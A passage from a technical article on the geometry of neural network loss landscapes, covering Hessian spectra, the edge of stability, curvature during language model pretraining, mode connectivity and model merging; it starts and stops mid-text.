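where the matrix B is the average over the examples of r·a·σ″(w·x)·xxᵀ, and r is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. If B has eigenvalues of both signs, some choice of δ lowers the loss for every γ except 0 and 1. If B's eigenvalues are all positive, the loss falls for some δ when γ is below 0 or above 1, and if they are all negative, when γ is between 0 and 1. Unless B is zero, part of the line therefore consists of saddle points, although another part may still consist of local minima. Martinelli and colleagues call the new directions of descent *escape dimensions*.

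In one experiment, a network of three units trained to imitate a target network of four got stuck at an error of about 10^−4. The experiment was then repeated from the same initial weights, but with one unit split into two nearly equal copies. The wider network followed almost the same path and slowed down at about the same loss, but then the two copies separated and the network reached the target's weights.

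Martinelli and colleagues contrast this account with the popular "lottery ticket" explanation. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that a large network contains small subnetworks, which they called winning tickets, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from their initial weights. They also conjectured that large networks train more easily because they contain more possible subnetworks, and so are more likely to contain a winning ticket. Many later writers have repeated the conjecture as though the experiments had confirmed it.

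If that were right, a network that contained a winning ticket would always succeed. Martinelli and colleagues trained networks with four hidden units to imitate a target network of the same size, and kept the initial weights that led to a loss below 10^−20. They then added one randomly initialized unit to each of these winning tickets, and only about 65% of the resulting networks succeeded. The extra unit changes the network's output, and therefore the error signal that every other unit receives, so it can move a winning ticket away from its solution.

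The number of tickets is also a poor guide to the benefit of width. A layer of m units contains m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24 groups of four, which is 70 for m = 8 and 495 for m = 12. If each group were an independent attempt that failed with probability p, the whole network would fail with probability at most p^70 or p^495. Even with p = 0.9, that would be 0.06% for eight units and about 10^−23 for twelve. Martinelli and colleagues estimated p from 4,000 networks with four units, and found that the measured failure rate fell far more slowly with width than this formula predicts. The groups share units and all respond to the same error, so they are far from independent. Two formulas that count fewer attempts, one of which counts only groups that share no units, came much closer, and the measured rates fell between their predictions.

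Escape dimensions explain how a particular trap can disappear, but they do not guarantee success. A wider network can have new bad minima, as the 49.1% rate of bad runs with one extra unit shows. Martinelli and colleagues also cite a count in which families of perfect solutions outnumber the families of saddle points inherited from narrower networks once a network is about one and a half times as wide as the task requires. The count does not measure how much of parameter space leads to each family. It also assumes that some network of finite width solves the task perfectly, which is true of the small imitation tasks but not of predicting text.

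## Curvature of the loss and how it changes during training

The signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues determine whether a critical point is a minimum. Throughout training, their sizes limit the learning rate (the multiple of the gradient that each step subtracts) and determine how much a change to the weights raises the loss. In a language model, these sizes can differ by a factor of more than a million, so the loss can curve far less along a random direction than along the direction of greatest curvature.

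### Measuring a matrix too large to store

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 4.9 × 10^19 entries, which would fill about 200 exabytes. Researchers can still multiply it by a vector without writing it down. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes from place to place, so for weights θ, a direction v and a small number ε,

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / (2ε).

This *Hessian-vector product* takes two gradient computations. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied it to open language models with up to 120 billion weights.

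If ε is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two gradients, and if it is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. On a model with 160 million weights, a few eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest when ε was between 10^−4 and 10^−3. At 10^−5 and at 10^−2, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no clear outliers.

Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The *Lanczos algorithm* keeps the intermediate vectors, makes them perpendicular to each other, and after m products replaces H with an m × m matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of H, most accurately at the two ends of the spectrum.

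The algorithm also estimates how many eigenvalues lie near each approximate eigenvalue it finds. It gives each approximate eigenvalue a weight, equal to the share of the starting vector's squared length that lies along the corresponding eigenvectors. A random vector in d dimensions has about k/d of its squared length in any fixed k-dimensional subspace, so in a billion dimensions a weight of 0.001 represents about a million eigenvalues.

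The number of products limits how small an eigenvalue the method can resolve. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m products resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. The 120-billion-weight run used ten products, enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a hundredth of the largest. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 on a model with 168 million weights, which resolves eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. Storing the 1,200 vectors took around 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 graphics processors.

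### A few steep directions and a long tail

Levent Sagun, Behrooz Ghorbani, Vardan Papyan and their colleagues measured the Hessian spectra of small networks and image classifiers between 2016 and 2020. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, with a few much larger outliers. In trained classifiers, the number of outliers was roughly the number of classes. Simple random matrices do not have this spectrum, although Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, found that real networks share some local statistics with random matrices.

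The shape follows largely from the way the loss depends on the weights. The weights determine the network's output f, and the output determines the loss ℓ. For a single weight w, the chain rule gives

d²ℓ/dw² = ℓ″(f)·(df/dw)² + ℓ′(f)·d²f/dw².

With many weights and outputs, the first term becomes the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. All negative curvature therefore comes from the second term, which contains the prediction error ℓ′(f). This term is zero if the network fits every example exactly. It also averages to zero if a language model's probabilities for the next token match the true ones, because the errors cancel over the possible next tokens.

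The Gauss-Newton matrix is a sum over examples, and each example contributes curvature only along directions that change its own outputs. With 60,000 images and ten outputs, the matrix has at most 600,000 directions of nonzero curvature, so a classifier with 25 million weights has at least 24.4 million flat directions. Examples of the same class tend to respond to the same weight changes, so their contributions add up along about one direction per class, and those directions become the outliers.

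This count cannot guarantee any flat directions in a language model. Meterez and colleagues averaged over 10 million tokens, and their model has 8,192 outputs, one per possible token, so the limit of 82 billion directions far exceeds the number of weights. They still found a steep head and a long tail. At batch sizes of 1 and 64 sequences, the head ended at around 8,192 directions, as expected if each token acts as a class. Most of the head lay in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the tokens. At a batch size of 1,024, this split disappeared.

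The tail followed a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix falling roughly like 1/i^0.96. This shape was the same for every batch size, and it was the same in the original weights as in the coordinates of *Adam*, the optimizer most developers use for language models. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This amounts to ordinary gradient descent on rescaled weights, and the Hessian in the rescaled weights is called the *preconditioned* Hessian.

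Studies agree less about negative curvature. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, trained models with 43 million to 787 million weights. After the first phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian was at most a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Meterez and colleagues found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is units that almost never switch on, whose tiny gradients make Adam divide by nearly zero.

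The measurement can also exaggerate negative curvature. Cai and colleagues point out that the lowest eigenvalue of a Hessian computed on one batch is, on average, below that of the full Hessian, because sampling noise adds some downward curvature. Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues in the 120-billion-weight model, but they call this spectrum only indicative because they did not know the model's training data and may have used text that was not part of it.

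Many practical methods assume that each layer's curvature is separate from that of the others. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. They compared each layer's part of the true Hessian-vector product with the product obtained by ignoring all other layers. The average error was 94% of the true product's length, and the average cosine between the two was 0.31. A change in one layer can thus greatly alter the gradient in another.

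### What a step costs

Suppose we change the weights by a step of length r in the direction of a unit vector v. To second order, the loss changes by

r·(∇L·v) + (r²/2)·vᵀHv.

For a random v the first term averages to zero, because v and −v are equally likely. The second equals r²/2 times Σλᵢvᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues and vᵢ the components of v along the eigenvectors. Each vᵢ² averages 1/d, so a random step costs on average

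r²·Tr(H)/(2d),

where Tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues. A step along the sharpest direction costs r²·λ_max/2, where λ_max is the sharpness, apart from the gradient term. The random step responds to the *mean* curvature and the other to the largest.

Suppose a network has a billion weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 along ten directions and zero along all the others. For a step of length 1, the curvature adds 50 to the loss if the step is along one of the ten steep directions, and 0.0000005 on average if the direction is random. A random step would have to be 10,000 times as long to add as much.

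The *effective rank* summarizes how many directions carry the curvature:

r_eff = Tr(H)² / Tr(H²).

This is the same formula as the effective number of dimensions of a Gaussian vector, with curvatures in place of variances. In the example, r_eff is 1,000²/100,000 = 10. The increase in loss from a random step has a relative spread of √(2/r_eff) across directions, which is 45% here.

The effective rank can be fragile. Suppose the billion other directions are not quite flat but have a curvature of 0.0001, a millionth of the sharpness:

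| | Other directions flat | Other directions with curvature 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 100 | 100 |
| Trace | 1,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost of a step of length 1, sharpest direction | 50 | 50 |
| Average cost of a step of length 1, random direction | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |
| Trace divided by sharpness | 10 | 1,010 |
| Effective rank | 10 | about 102,000 |

The many small eigenvalues now account for 99% of the increase in loss from a random step. The two spectra would look identical if plotted on a linear scale.

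A few visible outliers are not enough to establish Liang and colleagues' explanation for the success of evolution strategies. How long a random search takes on a quadratic bowl depends on the ratio of trace to sharpness, and the small eigenvalues also add to the trace. If the spectrum fell exactly like 1/i over all 168 million weights, the ratio would be about 20 and the effective rank about 230, yet half of the trace would come from outside the steepest 10,000 directions. The spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured also had a head, so its actual values would differ.

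The effective rank can understate the number of curved directions when some eigenvalues are negative. If half of the directions have curvature 1 and the other half −1, the trace is zero and so is the effective rank, although every direction is curved.

When each weight receives independent noise of standard deviation σ, the squared length of the step is about σ²d and the average curvature is Tr(H)/d, where H is the Hessian of the loss. The dimension d cancels, so the loss rises by σ²·Tr(H)/2 on average. This helps explain how a language model can keep most of its accuracy under small random changes to all its weights.

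### Landscape pictures and the scale of the weights

The familiar pictures of loss landscapes plot the loss over a plane through the trained weights, usually spanned by two random directions. By the calculation above, the curvature in such a picture is close to the mean curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) showed in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* that random slices therefore rarely identify saddle points correctly.

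A saddle point in a billion dimensions might have curvature +1 along 2,000 perpendicular directions, −1 along 1,000 and zero along the rest. The trace is then 1,000 and the squared eigenvalues add up to 3,000, so the curvature along a random direction averages 10^−6, with a standard deviation of about 8% of that. Almost every random slice looks like a minimum, although the loss falls along 1,000 perpendicular directions. With equal numbers of +1 and −1, the slices would look almost flat.

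Random slices are still useful for estimating the mean curvature, since a few evaluations of the loss along random lines are enough to estimate the trace of the Hessian without any Hessian-vector products. Böttcher and Wheeler show the extremes of curvature by plotting the loss on the plane spanned by the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, for networks with up to about 7 million weights. These plots show the saddle, but not how rare directions with such extreme curvature are.

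Pictures of the loss also depend on the scale of the weights. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a relu network can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the network's function. For example, a single relu unit with output a·relu(wx), trained on one example with x = 1 and target 1, has the loss ½(aw − 1)² when a and w are positive. Every positive pair with aw = 1 fits exactly. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and a² + w², so the sharpness is 2 for a = w = 1 but about 100 for a = 0.1 and w = 10. Both settings make the same predictions on all inputs, so they would have the same error on new data.

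Linking flatness to good predictions therefore requires a measure of flatness that accounts for this rescaling. Hao Li and colleagues, whose 2018 paper popularized pictures of the loss landscape, adjusted each random direction so that its parts have the same size as the matching groups of weights. This removes much of the dependence on scale, but the picture still shows an average over directions.

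Sharpness in the original weights still matters to gradient descent, because gradient descent also depends on the scale of the weights. In the example, the learning rate must stay below 1 at the first setting and below 0.02 at the second. Adam's rescaling reduces this difference but does not remove it. If Adam divides each weight's step by the current size of that weight's gradient, the preconditioned sharpness differs between the two settings by a factor of about 5 instead of 50.

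### Large gradients and small gains

In 2018 Guy Gur-Ari and colleagues reported that, soon after training begins, the gradient lies mostly in the small subspace spanned by the Hessian's top eigenvectors. A random direction would lie almost entirely outside that subspace, so chance does not explain the alignment. This finding seems to suggest that learning takes place in only a few dimensions.

Minhak Song, Kwangjun Ahn and Chulhee Yun tested this in 2024. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part of each update inside the top subspace. When they removed that part instead, the networks learned about as well as before, even though most of the update was gone.

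On a quadratic bowl, the gradient along a principal direction with curvature λ is g = λx, where x is the distance from the minimum. Moving to the minimum along that direction would reduce the loss by λx²/2, which equals g²/(2λ). Suppose one direction has curvature 100 and gradient 1, and another has curvature 0.01 and gradient 0.1. The first direction accounts for about 99% of the squared gradient but only about 1% of the remaining loss.

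Meterez and colleagues estimated how the remaining loss is distributed over the spectrum of their language model, using g²/(2λ) for a direction with gradient component g and eigenvalue λ. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, in the part of the tail they could resolve, this quantity fell only like 1/i^0.1 to 1/i^0.2, where i is the eigenvalue's rank, so much of the remaining loss was still in nearly flat directions. As a rough illustration, if the exponents were 0.15 for the loss and 0.96 for the eigenvalues across all 168 million directions, the steepest 1% would contain about 91% of the squared gradient but only 2% of the remaining loss.

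Another reason large gradients along steep directions achieve little is that consecutive steps can cancel. With learning rate η, a gradient step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is close to 2, this factor is close to −1, so each step crosses to the opposite side of the valley and nearly undoes the previous one. The steep walls keep most of the gradient in the top subspace, but progress comes from the smaller component along the valley floor.

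### The edge of stability

On a quadratic bowl, gradient descent is stable only up to a learning rate of 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that neural network training does not stay within this limit under full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient on all the training data. At a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, a process they called *progressive sharpening*. The sharpness then hovers there, at the *edge of stability*, while the loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

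With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. If the sharpness rises to 210, each step multiplies the distance x along the sharpest direction by −1.1, so the oscillation grows by 10% each time. On a true quadratic, gradient descent would diverge. But in a network, the sharpness S depends on the other weights, so the loss term ½S·x² has a gradient of ½x²∇S with respect to them. Gradient descent therefore moves these weights towards lower sharpness, faster as the oscillation grows. Once S is below 200, the oscillation shrinks again. Alex Damian and colleagues described this mechanism, *self-stabilization*, in 2022.

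*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces the jagged path with its average over time. For one unstable direction, the average sharpness changes at a rate proportional to

−∇S·∇L − ½⟨x²⟩‖∇S‖²,

where ⟨x²⟩ is the average squared oscillation. The sharpness stays at the threshold if this is zero, which fixes the size of the oscillation. Substituting that value back shows that the averaged path follows the negative gradient with the part that would raise the sharpness removed. Training can therefore make steady progress at the edge, provided that the loss can fall without the sharpness rising.

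Small batches change the stability threshold. Meterez and colleagues give an example with one weight θ and two equally likely losses, ½θ² and (3/2)θ². The average curvature is 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for η up to 1. But at η = 0.9, a step on one randomly chosen loss multiplies θ by 0.1 or −1.7, so θ² grows by 45% per step on average. The average of θ² grows without bound if η exceeds 0.8. Training with small batches can thus reach its stability limit while the full-batch sharpness is still below 2/η. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the quantity that settles at 2/η in stochastic gradient descent is *batch sharpness*, the expected curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient.

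Adam's threshold for the preconditioned sharpness depends on the learning rate η and on momentum, the share of the previous steps' direction that carries over into the next. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold of about 38/η at the usual momentum of 0.9, ignoring a small correction for weight decay.

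### Curvature in language model pretraining

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that models moved from sharp regions of the loss to flatter ones early in pretraining, the opposite of progressive sharpening. They pretrained models of the LLaMA-2 design, with 93 million and 170 million weights, on educational web text. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian started high and then fell steeply, and the loss along a fixed random direction formed a bowl that kept widening. The same happened in models with 270 million and 530 million weights, in GPT-2 and with two other optimizers.

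Sharpness was extremely low at the random initial weights and jumped after the first update, so its value at initialization would not have described the network one step later. The curves that Zhou and colleagues plot begin after this jump.

The high early sharpness may explain *warmup*, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. When Zhou and colleagues shortened warmup to 16 steps, the loss jumped and then stalled near the end of warmup, and it jumped higher at higher learning rates. The same problem occurred with Muon, an optimizer they consider much more stable than Adam. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate over an eightfold range of peaks, but it grew no further at twice the top of that range.

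Later in training, the width of the basin depended on the batch size. Zhou and colleagues trained the 170-million-weight model for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 million to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches reached a lower loss, and smaller ones ended in a basin that was wider along a random direction. Width along a random direction mainly reflects the mean curvature, so this result does not establish that the sharpest direction was also flatter.

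Their theory treats training as a random process that settles into basins with probabilities determined by

F = L + (τ/2)·log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom of the basin, det H is the product of the eigenvalues and τ, the noise scale, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Basins with lower F are more likely. The second term adds up contributions from every direction, so tiny differences count. If all 170 million curvatures in one basin are 1% smaller than in another, log det H differs by 1.7 million. The wider basin then wins despite a loss that is higher by 0.01, provided that τ is above about 10^−8.

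The formula assumes infinitely small steps, noise of a particular form, enough time to settle and only positive eigenvalues. Pretraining probably meets none of these conditions exactly. Still, one prediction held up well in experiments, namely that only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters late in training. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. Dividing only the learning rate by 4 gave a different curve. In another experiment, starting with small batches and enlarging them later reached nearly the same loss as using large batches throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens.

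The early flattening need not contradict progressive sharpening. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the learning rate allows it to rise. If the first update leaves the sharpness above the threshold for the learning rate, it must fall for training to be stable. Kalra and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-style models trained with Adam. The preconditioned sharpness fell as warmup raised the learning rate, stayed near the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed.

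This suggests that the learning rate pushes the sharpness down, whereas Zhou and colleagues argue that the learning rate can rise because the sharpness has fallen. Both effects may occur. The two groups also measured different matrices. Zhou and colleagues plot eigenvalues of the original Hessian, while Kalra and colleagues plot those of the preconditioned Hessian, and the two sets of eigenvalues need not rise and fall together.

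For larger models, Kalra and colleagues used *critical sharpness*, a measure that takes less computation. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Finding it takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For gradient descent on a quadratic, it equals the average of the curvatures along the principal directions, weighted by the squared gradient along each, so it cannot exceed the sharpness. By this measure, progressive sharpening continued throughout the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. A rise in critical sharpness can mean that the curvature has grown or that the gradient has turned towards directions of higher curvature. In small networks trained on full batches, critical sharpness stayed almost constant while the true sharpness rose, and then it jumped.

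Cai and colleagues looked for the edge of stability in more than 100 pretraining runs. At each of over 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, added just enough upward curvature to cancel the negative eigenvalues, and continued training on the result with various learning rates. At many checkpoints, this training was stable at learning rates slightly below the run's own and diverged at rates slightly above it. When the peak learning rate was far above the best value, the largest stable rate was about a tenth of the run's actual rate, and the final loss was worse.

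In their tests, the edge disappeared for small batches. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to the tests running for at most 50 steps, which covered few tokens when batches were small. Meterez's group continued training on their own quadratic approximation for up to a tenth of the token budget and varied both the learning rate and the batch size. At every batch size, training was within about a factor of two of instability. Halving the batch size could cause divergence when batches were small, but only the learning rate mattered when they were large.

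From a checkpoint 80% of the way through training, the same approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% over the next 5% to 7% of the run, but from the 10% checkpoint it failed almost immediately. The spectrum also changed little between the halfway point and the end, so the geometry is much more stable near the end of pretraining than at the start. As the learning rate decayed, the runs moved away from the edge of stability and the curvature began to grow again, so the sharpness of a finished model depends partly on the learning-rate schedule in its last steps.

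## The shape of the set of good solutions

If the loss barely curves along most directions, the weights can move along those directions with little change in the loss. The solutions of a large network therefore usually form a set with many dimensions rather than isolated points, and training only has to reach some part of that set.

### Counting equations

A network with one output fits a training example exactly if that output equals the target, which is one equation in the weights. One equation in n unknowns typically leaves a surface of n − 1 dimensions, just as x² + y² + z² = 1 leaves the two-dimensional surface of a ball. Each further equation typically removes one more dimension. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, used this to find that with n weights and m examples, where m is smaller than n, the set of weights with zero loss usually has dimension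 n − m.

The tent network has seven weights and three examples, so its zero-loss set should have four dimensions. Rescaling the two units accounts for two of them. The other two come from moving the bends in the graph. The first bend can lie anywhere between x = 0 and x = 1 and the second anywhere between x = 1 and x = 2, as long as the slopes change so that the curve still passes through all three points. These curves differ away from the training examples. With the first bend at 0.5, the output at x = 0.5 is 0, whereas the original tent gives 0.5.

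The count holds for almost all choices of labels, but not every one. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x and is trained on one example, x = 1 with target 0. The solutions to w₁w₂ = 0 form two lines that cross at the origin, where the set is not a smooth curve. If the target is 0.01 instead, the solutions form the smooth curve w₁w₂ = 0.01. Cooper's proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that the exceptional targets have zero volume, so an arbitrarily small change to the labels can remove any such crossing. Targets of exactly 0 are common in real data, but *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves that, if the network is a smooth function, ordinary training almost never runs into a crossing point.

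The curve w₁w₂ = 0.01 also has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, so counting dimensions cannot show that the solutions form a single piece. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2020) describes the zero-loss set as a "possibly disconnected" manifold, and the proofs that it is connected rely on strong assumptions, such as layers with more units than there are training examples.

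The set can also be empty, because some networks cannot fit their data exactly. Cooper proved that exact fits exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, but few practical networks are that wide. With b outputs, each example contributes b equations, and the dimension falls to n − bm. This count does not apply directly to the pretraining of language models, which usually have fewer weights than training tokens and do not fit their text exactly. Researchers have to study the shape of their solution sets by experiment.

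### Copies of the same network

Some changes to the weights leave a network's function the same whatever the data. One is to reorder the hidden units in a layer along with their weights. A layer of h units has h! orderings, which is about 10^1,166 for 512 units. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about 10^3,500 equivalent copies of every solution for a network with three such layers, and about 10^55,000 for the image classifier ResNet50.

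Reordering hidden units produces separate copies of a solution and adds no dimensions to the set. Rescaling adds one dimension for each relu unit. If the three-layer network classifies images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, it has 932,362 weights, and rescaling gives 1,536 dimensions. Fitting 60,000 images exactly imposes 600,000 equations, one for each output on each image. If the network can satisfy them, they leave at least 332,362 dimensions, so rescaling accounts for at most about 0.5% of the total. Unless many units are redundant, moving along most of the other dimensions changes the network's outputs on inputs outside its training set.

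The copies make it risky to average two networks. The tent network and its copy with the two units swapped both fit the three examples perfectly. Averaging their parameters gives both units input weight 1, bias −0.5 and output weight −0.5, so the outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, −0.5 and −1.5. The loss is 1.5, almost seven times that of the best constant output.

### Paths between separately trained networks

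Training the same architecture twice from different random weights produces two networks that perform about equally well. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that the straight line between two such networks in parameter space usually passes through networks that perform very badly. For the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the test error in the middle of the line was 90%, the same as guessing. The two solutions therefore appear to lie in separate valleys of the loss surface.

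They then looked for a route with one bend. They placed a third set of weights, θ, at the midpoint of the line and connected it to the two networks with straight segments. At each training step, they picked a random point on this route, computed the gradient of the loss there and moved θ to lower that loss, keeping the two trained networks fixed. For a point halfway between the first network and θ, for example, the gradient with respect to θ is half the gradient at that point.

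After this training, the loss and the test error were nearly constant along the whole route. The existence of such a low-loss path between two trained networks is called *mode connectivity*. The path is not unique. For the same pair of VGG-16 networks, two searches with different random seeds put the bend at points 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart.

Rescaling cannot explain these paths, because the function changes along them. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of the network at one endpoint with those of a network elsewhere on the path. Once the second network was about 40% of the way along, the pair did as well as the two endpoints combined. Combining networks improves predictions when their errors differ, and copies of one function would make the same errors.

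Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a method that chemists use to study reactions. They connected two trained networks with a chain of intermediate networks and let each one move downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that it did not slide back to the endpoints. They added networks to the chain wherever the loss was still high. The final paths had almost the same training loss throughout, although the test error rose slightly. For the larger architectures, any two of the trained networks shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images.

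Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all parameter settings below some low loss form one connected region. Their paths joined ten networks per architecture, which is good evidence about the networks that training produces but little evidence about low-loss regions that training never reaches. Connectedness also depends on network size. Earlier work that they cite found high barriers between the minima of a network with three hidden units, and the barriers disappeared as units were added.

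The low-loss region is wider than a one-dimensional path. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, connected many independently trained networks through low-loss simplexes, which generalize triangles to higher dimensions. There is no settled theory of why this works. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, argues that the common theoretical explanations fail to account for mode connectivity and proposes one based on how the singular values of the weight matrices change during training.

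### Straight lines after shared training

The loss is sometimes low even along the straight line between two solutions. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the examples in a different random order. They measured the *barrier*, the highest error on the line between the copies minus the average error of the two copies.

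With k = 0, the copies start from identical weights and differ only in the random order and alteration of the images. In every network except a small one for handwritten digits, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of guessing. This barrier vanished if the copies shared some early training. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 needed 3% of the training to be shared and VGG-16 needed 1.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ResNet-50 needed 20%.

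Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave some copies a full training run after the split, regardless of k, and found barriers indistinguishable from those between the other copies. So for these networks, the first few percent of training largely determines which linearly connected region the network ends up in, and later randomness determines only its position within that region.

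These regions have many dimensions. Yunis trained up to 300 copies of LeNet, a small classifier, from a shared early point. Three hundred points can span at most 299 dimensions, and the spread of the copies did not appear to fall to zero before that limit. Computing costs kept Yunis from training more copies, so the true number of dimensions could be much larger.

### Undoing permutations

Barriers may separate independently trained networks because the networks learned similar units in a different order, as in the swapped tent networks. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that the line between any two networks has no barrier.

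Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by matching the units of two networks. One of their methods compares the units' weights. In the tent example, the units have weights (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, −2), listed as input weight, bias and output weight. If the units of the two networks are paired in their given order, the inner products of their weights sum to −2. If they are paired the other way round, the sum is 8. The method picks the pairing with the larger sum, which undoes the swap and reduces the loss at the midpoint from 1.5 to 0.

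For one hidden layer, a standard algorithm quickly finds the best pairing of units. With more layers the problem is NP-hard, because the order of units in one layer affects the comparison in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore adjusted one layer at a time until nothing improved, which usually took seconds to minutes. This eliminated the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and made it much lower in other cases.

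According to *BUMP* (2026), the method worked only for networks with a certain kind of normalization and 16 to 32 times the usual width, although later work extended it to other normalizations. A barrier remained on ImageNet. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line, and concluded that linear connectivity comes from the training procedure rather than the architecture. Linear connectivity also develops gradually, since reordering does not remove the barriers between networks at the start of training. The conjecture is therefore about the solutions that training finds, and it would be false as a claim about all good solutions.

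*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger reading of the conjecture, even for trained networks. In the weaker one, each pair of networks has some reordering that removes the barrier between them, but network A might need one order to match B and another to match C. In the stronger one, each network has a single order that works with all the others. The popular picture of one shared basin requires the stronger reading, which low barriers between pairs are not enough to establish.

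*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in linear networks (those without activation functions) with invertible weight matrices, a path can connect any two solutions after a suitable reordering of units. The solution set splits into pieces according to the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two units changes signs, which moves a solution to another piece. The curve w₁w₂ = 0.01 stays in two pieces because its network has only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to swap.

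### Merging language models

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, have other symmetries besides reordering their units. Their layers communicate by reading from and adding to a shared vector. Rotating that vector, and changing the weights that read and write it to match, can leave the function unchanged, depending on how the model normalizes the vector. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that considering only reorderings is too narrow. Using a broader class of symmetries, they found lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models.

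The results for larger models are mixed. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that the barrier stayed low for open language models in the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights, but was much higher for OLMo-7B, which is about the same size. So the number of weights alone does not determine whether the barrier between two pretrained models is low.

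Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are a much easier case, since they share all of pretraining. Developers often *merge* them by averaging their weights. If the loss is roughly quadratic between two models that differ by Δ, the loss at the midpoint is the average of the two losses minus ΔᵀHΔ/8, where H is the Hessian. The merged model therefore has a lower loss than that average whenever the loss curves upward between them. If the curvature turns negative somewhere between them, the quadratic formula no longer applies and a barrier can appear.

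*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) states that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are considerably better connected than independently trained ones. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) attributes this to their long shared history and large number of weights, but says neither guarantees a safe merge. Longer fine-tuning makes merging harder. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the barrier between pairs of fine-tuned models grew with training time, but stayed below 0.35 even after five times the reference duration, by which point the models had overfitted. That experiment limited fine-tuning to low-rank changes, which may have kept the models closer together than full fine-tuning would.

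### Channels that run to infinity

The set of good solutions can also extend without limit. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long valleys along which the loss keeps falling, more and more slowly, while some weights grow without bound. In the bowl picture, by contrast, a minimum lies at finite weights.

In such a channel, two units have nearly the same input weights and huge output weights of opposite sign. Suppose their input weights are w + ε and w − ε, and their output weights are 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Their joint contribution is

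[σ((w + ε)x) − σ((w − ε)x)] / (2ε),

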